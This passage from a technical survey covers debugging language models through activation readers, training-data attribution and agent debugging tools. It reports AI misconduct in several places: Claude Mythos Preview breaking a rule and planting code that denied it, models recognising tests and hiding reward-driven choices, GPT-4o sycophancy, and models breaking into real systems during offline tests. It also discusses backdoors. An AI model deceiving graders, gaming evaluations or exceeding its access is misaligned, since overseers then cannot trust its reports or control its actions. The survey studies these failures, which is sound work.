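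NLA descriptions of the same model did mention errors in reward models, and sometimes named the invented research paper from which the model had learned about them. These mentions came from an NLA that read activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint. Other NLAs, which read from two thirds of the way through, mentioned only the individual habits.

The choice of tokens also matters. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce about five million tokens. Reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore sampled 50 tokens from each transcript when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. In one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, they found fewer cases this way than by reading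 what the model had written. The descriptions did not mention being in a test even right beside a written remark about it.

A description that omits something is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it. A developer who suspects a particular cause should look at several layers and choose tokens close to where the behaviour begins, rather than rely on a random sample.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so its description may also include conclusions that the original model never reached. If an activation contained only "grew up in Moscow", the verbalizer might write that the model inferred that the user speaks Russian. An SAE does much simpler arithmetic, so it has less opportunity to add such conclusions, though a person can still draw the wrong conclusion from its labels.

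### From a description to a test

These errors make the readers more useful for forming hypotheses than for confirming them. A developer can look for a theme that recurs across tokens, write down what else would have to be true if the theme were accurate, and check that without the reader. The researchers edited the prompt and then searched the training data in the language-switching case, and used an attribution graph in the arithmetic case. Editing the prompt usually takes the least effort of these checks, so it is sensible to try first.

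An NLA also offers a test that uses its own descriptions. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that the model was already planning to end the second line with "rabbit". They edited the text so that it described a mouse instead, changing "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

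Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

Finally, they added this difference, at a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the end of the first line. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

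The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made that word more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

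### Neuronpedia and Silico

Few developers will train an NLA themselves. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Anyone can use these NLAs to generate descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website with interactive tools for exploring models. The site also hosts a demonstration of Ayonrinde and Lindsey's lens. The descriptions are ordinary text, so a developer can search them or ask a language model to summarise thousands at once, as the researchers did when they counted mentions of each language.

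With such tools, the developer still has to decide which experiment to run. Silico, which the interpretability company Goodfire launched in April 2026, gives more of this work to an AI agent. According to a promotional profile, AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the user states a research goal, and the agent plans experiments, runs them across several computers and returns the results to the user. The agent can use SAEs, tests of cause and effect, methods for tracing behaviour to training data, and probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property in a model's activations. Silico is meant for models of language, images, biology and robotics.

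Goodfire claims on its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, that Silico lets developers see when a prediction depends on a spurious correlation and find problems such as too little training before they affect performance. The page gives no figures for how often Silico finds the right cause. Silico began as an internal tool. It costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

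Automating the experiments could make a thorough investigation much less work, but it also makes chance findings more likely, as in the search through 200 slices. The team should therefore ask how many features the agent examined and repeat the important experiments on new inputs.

### Complete explanations or useful ones

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, identifying every part and how they work together. Teams at two leading AI companies have since changed their priorities.

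Google DeepMind's team was the first of the two to announce this, in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress towards complete explanations had disappointed them. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, which they judged largely by how accurately a few features could reconstruct an activation. The SAEs improved on this measure, but the team could not say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from trying SAEs on specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for. When developers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

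Nanda and colleagues' main example of practical work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. Researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction linked to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and the researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognised tests. Some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect of subtracting the direction, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to rule out.

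A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models have taken harmful actions in the real world, such as breaking into computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

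Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but used one anyway and added a variable to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work, but nothing in the model's written output, including its reasoning, did. A developer who had only the output might have attributed this to carelessness.

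There is still a good case for the older aim. A partial reading can help a developer find one cause of a failure, but it can't show that there are no others. NLAs also don't show how a model carries out a calculation or combines information across layers. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may not be able to describe the trigger, even though methods that examine its internal mechanisms can detect it.

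An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how practical work measures success. Researchers who study a model's internals have to compete with simpler methods that use only its inputs and outputs, and the projects that win this comparison may not be the ones that teach anyone how the model works. The essay criticises NLAs in particular, because nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it. This is a serious problem for someone who wants an explanation, but it matters less to a developer who only needs a lead and has another way to test it, as the researchers did when they searched for mistranslated training data.

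Complete explanations may also be more achievable than the two teams assume. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Almost no neurons were interpretable in the last layer of InceptionV1, a closely studied image model. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, and no change to its size or training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports being able to understand most neurons in far larger models.

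Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and calls the argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only a first step towards explaining how millions of them produce an answer. Nanda and colleagues want to judge this kind of research by its results on practical tasks, not dismiss it. It has already produced some practical results. Attribution graphs came from the effort to break models into parts, and researchers used one to check the NLA's account of the ignored tool result.

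## Tracing a behaviour to training data and rewards

In the language-switching case, Anthropic's researchers had a clue from the model's activations about what kind of training data to look for. Developers often have only the odd behaviour itself, and must work out which of several hundred thousand examples, or which of many rewards, caused it. The best test is to remove the suspected cause, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour goes away. Because retraining is expensive, most investigations start with weaker evidence.

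### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be checked too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures confirmed that the behaviour had changed but did not identify the cause, since a new model differs from the old one in many ways. At the time, OpenAI did not find them especially alarming.

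Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "Nerdy" one whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

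This is only a correlation. The system prompt alone might have led the model to mention goblins, or people who choose a nerdy personality might ask more questions about fantasy games. But neither easily explains why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that the personality training was the cause.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs for the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, because it gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

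Comparing outputs for the same task is better evidence than the figures from ChatGPT, because it rules out the possibility that some tasks both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores. However, an output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have depended on the general style. Reinforcement learning would spread the word in either case, along with everything else in the high-scoring outputs. A developer who wanted to keep the playfulness and remove the goblins would need to know whether the reward favoured the word or the style. They could replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in each output and score it again. OpenAI does not mention trying this.

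OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared in other responses. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. This is consistent with the habit having spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it, as the hostile answers did in the insecure-code experiment. But some other change in training could also have raised both rates. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test.

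The habit could also pass from one model to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples, and OpenAI takes some of these examples from earlier models' outputs. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often.

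GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This is stronger evidence of cause than the earlier comparisons, because OpenAI made a change and observed the result. But the model had already been trained, so the drop implicates the personality and not the reward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. A later model trained without the reward or the creature words would test the explanation properly, though OpenAI still would not know which of the two changes had mattered more.

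### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The goblins were easy to count once someone thought to do so, but a year earlier OpenAI had missed a more serious problem for which it had no measure. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

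Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer, and two new rewards each add 0.6. A flattering answer loses 0.4 points overall with either new reward alone but gains 0.2 with both, so training with both will encourage flattery. A team that tested the new rewards only separately would not see the problem.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was based on. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in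 such a trial. The expert testers judged the model by their own sense of how it should behave, which did not depend on those ratings.

OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after completing the release. The rollback reversed every change at once, so OpenAI could not tell from it which change had caused the sycophancy. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over testers' concerns even when the metrics look good.

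### Scoring examples by their influence

OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin", but flattery has no single word to search for. Training-data attribution instead scores every training example by its effect on a particular output. Ideally, the score would be the change in the output if developers removed that example and retrained the model, but doing this for a million examples would take a million training runs.

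Influence functions estimate the change using only the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to a text, and ∇L is its gradient. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. High curvature means that the rest of the training data strongly constrains a weight. Multiplying the gradient for z by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would shift without z, and multiplying that shift by the gradient for q estimates the resulting change in the loss on q. A positive score means that removing z would make the output less likely.

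Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 4 and 1 and no interaction between them. The gradient is (2, 1) for the output, (3, 0) for training example A and (1, 2) for training example B. Then

I(A, q) = (2 × 3)/4 + (1 × 0)/1 = 1.5

I(B, q) = (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × 2)/1 = 2.5

If there are 1,000 training examples, removing B would raise the loss on the output by about 2.5/1,000, or 0.0025, and removing A would raise it by 0.0015. A matters less because it affects only the first weight, which the other examples would mostly keep from changing. Without the curvature, A would have seemed more important, with a score of 6 against B's 4.

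A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so nobody can use the formula directly on a large model. GradSim ignores curvature and compares only gradients, which would rank A first here. TrackStar estimates curvature from how compressed gradients vary together, and K-FAC approximates it for each layer using two much smaller tables. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, nudging the model towards and away from a text it has generated, then measuring how the loss on each training example changes. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

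The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rare for neural networks. It estimates the effect of removing each example separately, so it can miss the effect of a group. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, although the model would not have learned the fact if all 50 were missing.

### Tests on language models

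Testing these methods requires knowing which examples taught the model a particular fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, ensured this by training a small language model on invented facts, such as the output of a fictitious function. For each method, they measured what share of the documents that taught a fact it ranked at the top. One method, TRAK, found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. A version of K-FAC dropped from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

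Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the loss. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the standard gradient for that token is

∇L = (1 − p) · ∇L′

where L′ is the loss −log(p/(1 − p)). Once the model has learned a fact well, p might be 0.99 for the token that states it. The factor of 1 − p then shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of its size under L′, while less predictable words around it keep most of theirs. The usual method also averages over the whole document, which dilutes the important token further. Using L′ and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the proportion of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts.

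Sindlinger and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on ordinary text with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences made the difference. They then measured what share of the ten sentences each tracing method scored highest came from the removed set. The best result was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" and between 30% and 51% for the other three patterns. For facts, no method exceeded 35%.

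A sentence from outside the removed set may still have helped, since "The boy hurt his knee" could teach a model something about "The boy hurt himself". But many of the sentences selected for facts look unhelpful for tracing where the model learned them. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences selected using K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, for instance Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both.

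These tests compared each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For two of the four grammatical patterns, measuring influence on the correct answer alone was not enough. A developer investigating a failure should therefore give the method both the model's actual output and the correct one.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and the results depended on each test's design. It makes sense to try a keyword search first, because it takes very little compute, and to treat the top-ranked examples from any method only as possible causes.

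### Confirming a suspect by retraining

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) follows one fault from discovery to retraining. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor, but complied if the user also asked for no more than 50 words. An earlier version refused both requests. The fault appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

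To find the pairs responsible, the researchers collected prompts on which the two versions behaved differently. They subtracted the activations for the old answer from those for the new one and averaged the results into a single direction. They then did the same subtraction for each training pair, rejected answer from preferred, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time:

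| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that had generated it | 84% |

Removing the pairs is the clearest test of whether they caused the behaviour. Swapping the answers had a larger effect, but it also added many new examples of refusal, which could have reduced harmful answers even if the original pairs had been harmless. Ranking every pair cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model to judge them. The cheapest method also produced the largest reduction in harmful answers when 30,000 pairs were removed, although both alternatives did better with the smallest number of removals.

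The ranking does not fully explain the fault. The lowest-ranked pairs trained the model to refuse, and the scores do not show why these pairs had less effect than the ones that trained it to comply.

Few developers could repeat this experiment on a commercial model, because they would need its training data and a copy from before the fault appeared. Ai2 (2026), which makes Olmo, publishes both. Leon Bergen, a researcher at Goodfire, told Ai2 that having them let the team change one part of the training and measure the effect instead of guessing which part caused the fault.

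### Predicting what data will teach

Finding such pairs before training would take less work. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes in words what people reward when they choose between two answers. The method uses an SAE to find features that often distinguish the two answers, then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the answer's length. On LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. Across seven datasets, predictions from these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

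Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it merely accompanies what people liked. After they relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, the safety score on a standard test rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether such features predict how training will change a model. They ran preference pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, before its DPO training and recorded which SAE features were more active in the preferred answers. They then grouped similar features and similar examples. For each combination of the two, they calculated

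Δ = (average difference inside the group of examples) − (average difference outside it)

The difference, Δ, is the features' activity in the preferred answer minus their activity in the rejected one. If Δ is positive for praise-related features on physics questions, training should make the model more flattering about physics.

A developer sees the results as two maps, one of the data and one of the concepts. Clicking on a cluster brings up a description, examples and the strongest combinations. In Goodfire's online viewer, a tick means that Δ has the same sign in both halves of the data. Pure noise would produce a tick half the time, so the size of the effect and the examples are more informative than the tick.

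Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed overall (R² = 0.9), and for 58% of the variation in changes specific to certain kinds of prompt. The comparison used prompts from Dolci, so it does not show how well the predictions hold for prompts unlike the training data.

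Some of the discoveries would have been hard to make with ordinary tests. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's account of the same work, reports that scores on general tests of sycophancy barely changed after training, even though the model had begun to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. The model had also become more likely to write stories in which characters kill fish by passing wind in a pond, because the dataset ranked such stories above refusals.

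These behaviours were harder to fix than to find. The researchers tried to prevent four behaviours that occurred only with certain prompts, including the physics flattery. The best intervention reduced each one on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links. Removing the examples of questionable fan fiction did not fully work, probably because related examples taught the same habit. An earlier stage of the training data also contained a larger set of such stories.

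Bhalla and colleagues had more success reducing mentions of goblins, which they had planted in 5% of the examples at two stages of training. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests, and all four interventions greatly reduced these mentions. However, they had built their goblin detector from examples written for that purpose, so the experiment shows only that developers can suppress a habit they already know about. Goodfire says the method can also find the planted goblins, but gives no figures.

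Sometimes there is nothing suspicious to read in the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used training examples that make a model prefer a particular animal, place or politician without appearing to mention it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing wrong with them. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the examples, added this average to its activations while it answered questions such as "Who is your favourite leader?", and counted how often it named the target. They then trained the model to check:

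| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of three changes out of four, but it badly underestimated the effect for Reagan and got New York completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added average and chose the best result, whereas a developer would have to pick a strength without knowing the answer, and would have to think of asking about favourite leaders. For the panda data, the prediction took seven and a half minutes on one GPU, while training the model took 42 minutes, so with a model of this size a developer can run the training and check the result.

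## Debuggers for prompts and agents

Many developers build on a language model that someone else trained, and most of them can't retrain it, search its training data or read its activations. They control the prompt and the agent program, the ordinary code that sends prompts to the model, runs the tools the model calls and passes back the results. When something goes wrong, the fault may be in the prompt, the agent program, a tool or the model.

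Suppose an agent books a hotel for 4 March when the customer wanted 3 April. The calendar tool gave the date as 03/04 without indicating which number was the month. The agent program had cut the customer's country from the prompt to save space, the developer's instructions didn't mention date formats, and the model took 03 as the month without checking. Changing any one of these could have prevented the mistake, so the developer has to decide which to call the fault.

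Nothing in this run would produce an error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of a bad early decision may not show until many steps later. By then a developer has a lot to read. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study of software development agents in which the average run used between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent.

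### Writing and testing prompts

Prompts are easy to change, but people often misjudge the effect. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without AI expertise tried out prompts opportunistically instead of systematically, generalised too much from what they saw, and expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would.

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied 16 people who asked a language model for help with using software. Some thought it worked like a search engine, and one who typed in keywords from the task needed several rounds of clarification. Only two participants broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants saw little use for the guidelines on writing prompts because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own prompts.

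Better feedback may not be enough to fix this. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers, who had trouble writing and editing prompts for problems at their own skill level, even when the researchers' software automatically checked whether the resulting code was correct. In Norman's terms, they still faced the gulf of execution, because they could know that a prompt had failed without knowing what to write instead. Current models probably handle vague prompts better than the models in these studies did, but people can still judge a prompt by too few outputs.

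*ChainForge* (2023) is a visual toolkit that makes it easier to look at more responses. The developer writes a prompt with blanks, lists values to fill them and selects several models. ChainForge then sends every combination to the models and displays the responses side by side. Two versions of a prompt, three models, 20 customer questions and five repeats of each would produce 2 × 3 × 20 × 5 = 600 responses. The developer can also score the responses automatically and plot the results.

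For example, an old prompt might get 15 of the 20 questions right. The developer rewrites it, tests the new version on the five questions the old one got wrong, and gets five correct answers. But the new prompt gets only 17 of the 20 right, because it fails three questions that the old one answered correctly. A side-by-side display would show those three.

This works when the developer can list the inputs in advance. An agent's fortieth prompt contains the results of the previous 39 steps, so the developer can't write it in advance. To test a change at that step, the developer has to stop a real run there.

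### How AgentStepper works

AgentStepper, which Hutter and Pradel built for agents that write and repair software, can pause an agent as an ordinary debugger pauses a program. It pauses at the events that matter for the agent's behaviour, which repeat in a cycle: the program sends a prompt, the model responds, the program runs a tool, and the tool returns its output. An ordinary debugger would also work on the agent program, but it would mostly show details such as how the program contacts the model's server.

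The interface looks like two chat windows side by side. One shows the messages between the program and the model, and the other shows those between the program and the tools. Both are in chronological order, so a developer can compare the model's requests with what the tools did.

AgentStepper uses a language model to condense each event into one sentence. Agents tend to resend the same long instructions in every cycle, so AgentStepper also gives the model the preceding event and asks it to mention only what is new. The developer can open the full message behind any summary or display the differences between two messages. This matters because a summary could leave out the detail that caused the failure, such as the ambiguous date in the hotel booking.

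A third panel lists every change the agent has made to the code. After each tool call, AgentStepper saves a snapshot of the files and has a language model write a short description of what changed. Agents often work on a private copy of the code and hand over their changes only if they consider the run successful, so without the snapshots, a failed run may leave the developer with no code to inspect.

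By default, there is a breakpoint before and after each event. While the agent is paused, the developer can rewrite the prompt, the model's response, the tool call or the tool's output. In the hotel example, they could change "03/04" to "3 April" in the calendar's output and let the agent continue. If it now books the right night, the ambiguous date was probably part of the cause. This is the same kind of test as Zeller's edit to the paused sorting program.

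To use AgentStepper, the developer adds a few function calls to the agent program. For instance, just before the program sends a prompt, it passes the prompt to AgentStepper, which returns either the original or the developer's edited version. Hutter and Pradel connected three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

### Twelve people look for two bugs

Hutter and Pradel tested AgentStepper with 12 computer science students and PhD candidates. Half used it, and the other half read the agents' logs in an ordinary code editor. All 12 answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent had got stuck repeating the same edit. They then tried to find the bug in the agent program in each of two failed runs, with 12 minutes per run.

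| | Logs only | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| First bug found | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Second bug found | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The AgentStepper group has only five people in the bug rows because the researchers left out a participant who already knew the two agents. Across both bugs, the success rate was 17% with logs and 60% with AgentStepper.

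Hutter and Pradel report that this difference was statistically significant for each bug, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. Suppose the tool made no difference, and four of the 11 people would have found the first bug either way. The chance that at least three of those four would end up in the group of five is

[C(4,3) · C(7,2) + C(4,4) · C(7,1)] / C(11,5) = (84 + 7)/462 ≈ 20%

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The same result on a second bug adds some support, but less than a second group of people would have, because the same 11 people looked for both bugs. The study is encouraging, but it can't establish how much AgentStepper helps, or whether it helps at all.

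AgentStepper may have helped with one of the bugs because its code history shows when an expected change is missing. The bug kept edits by RepairAgent, an agent that fixes faulty programs, from reaching the code, although they were reported as successful. This was much harder to see in the logs. A fairer comparison might have given the other group a list of code changes too. Both groups also worked from recorded runs, so the study provides little evidence about breakpoints and live editing.

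AgentStepper's users felt significantly more successful at answering comprehension questions about the run, but their median score was only three percentage points higher. A clear display may make people more confident in their mental model of an agent without making that model much more accurate.

### Going back and trying again

AGDebugger, an earlier tool for teams of agents, lets developers return to a previous point in a run. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues based it on interviews with five Microsoft developers (*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2025). These developers had to read long conversations between agents as plain text and restart the whole run to test any change, even if the problem appeared near the end.

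AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message. When a developer edits an old message, it restores the agents to their state just before that message and starts a new branch of the conversation. A diagram shows the branches in parallel columns so the developer can compare what happened after each edit. The restoration is only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the full state of the browser or the website's server. It also could not take back an email that an agent had already sent.

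Epperson and colleagues tested their debugger on a team of five agents that kept answering two research questions incorrectly. One was how many times the Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 batted that season. The team exchanged 71 messages and gave the wrong answer. The coordinating agent gave instructions that were too general and left out steps such as sorting the table of statistics, and the browsing agent misread the table. The agents also tended to default to a famous player from that team.

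In the first part of the study, six people diagnosed these failures, once with AGDebugger and once with a version that lacked resets and the diagram. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried any edits. In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer, which two of them managed to do. Most of their edits made instructions more specific, simplified a task or changed the plan.

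So there is no evidence here that rewinding improves diagnosis. It let participants test their ideas, and they rated it 4.9 out of 5, but those who knew what had gone wrong usually couldn't fix it within half an hour. Epperson and colleagues also list telling whether an edit had any effect as an open problem. If a team of agents succeeds 30% of the time from a given point without any edit, one success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. The developer would need to run the agents from that point several times with and without the edit and compare the success rates.

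### Searching many runs

Developers need to examine many runs to learn how often a problem occurs. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to summarise, search and group large collections of agent transcripts. A developer could ask it to find every run in which an agent gave up early or claimed to have done a test it had skipped.

This kind of search can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests that should have been offline. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August.

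Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but weaker evidence about incidents that don't resemble them, because Anthropic designed the search knowing what the four looked like.

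### Naming the step at fault

A developer might also want a program to point to the step where a run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, define the target as

t* = the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed

DeFA uses a language model to work out how each step used the results of earlier ones. It then flags suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table from step 12 had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and included the film just below it. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the human annotators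 had.

DeFA doesn't rerun anything, so a language model judges whether a correction would have rescued the run. *Who&When Pro*, a collection of failed runs for testing such tools, gets more certain answers by replaying a successful run up to some step and introducing an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the run then fails. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead had people annotate 1,140 long runs that had failed naturally. The table compares these collections with Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that most of this work builds on. The simple method gives a language model the whole record and asks for the faulty step.

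| Benchmark | Average steps per run | Origin of the errors | Simple method, exact step | Best reported method, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | Natural | 18% | 53% |
| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | 7.5 (all runs) | Planted | 70% | 80% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | Natural | 8% | 24% |

Deng and colleagues obtained the results in the first two rows using GLM-5.2, and Zhang and colleagues obtained those in the last row using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The differences between rows therefore reflect the model as well as the length of the runs and the kind of error.

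DeFA's lead on Who&When also depends on how strict the scoring is. The simple method named the exact step 18% of the time but came within one step 47% of the time. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, DeFA scores 72% and the simple method 69%. A developer would probably read a few steps on either side of the answer anyway, and for that purpose the two methods are almost equally useful.

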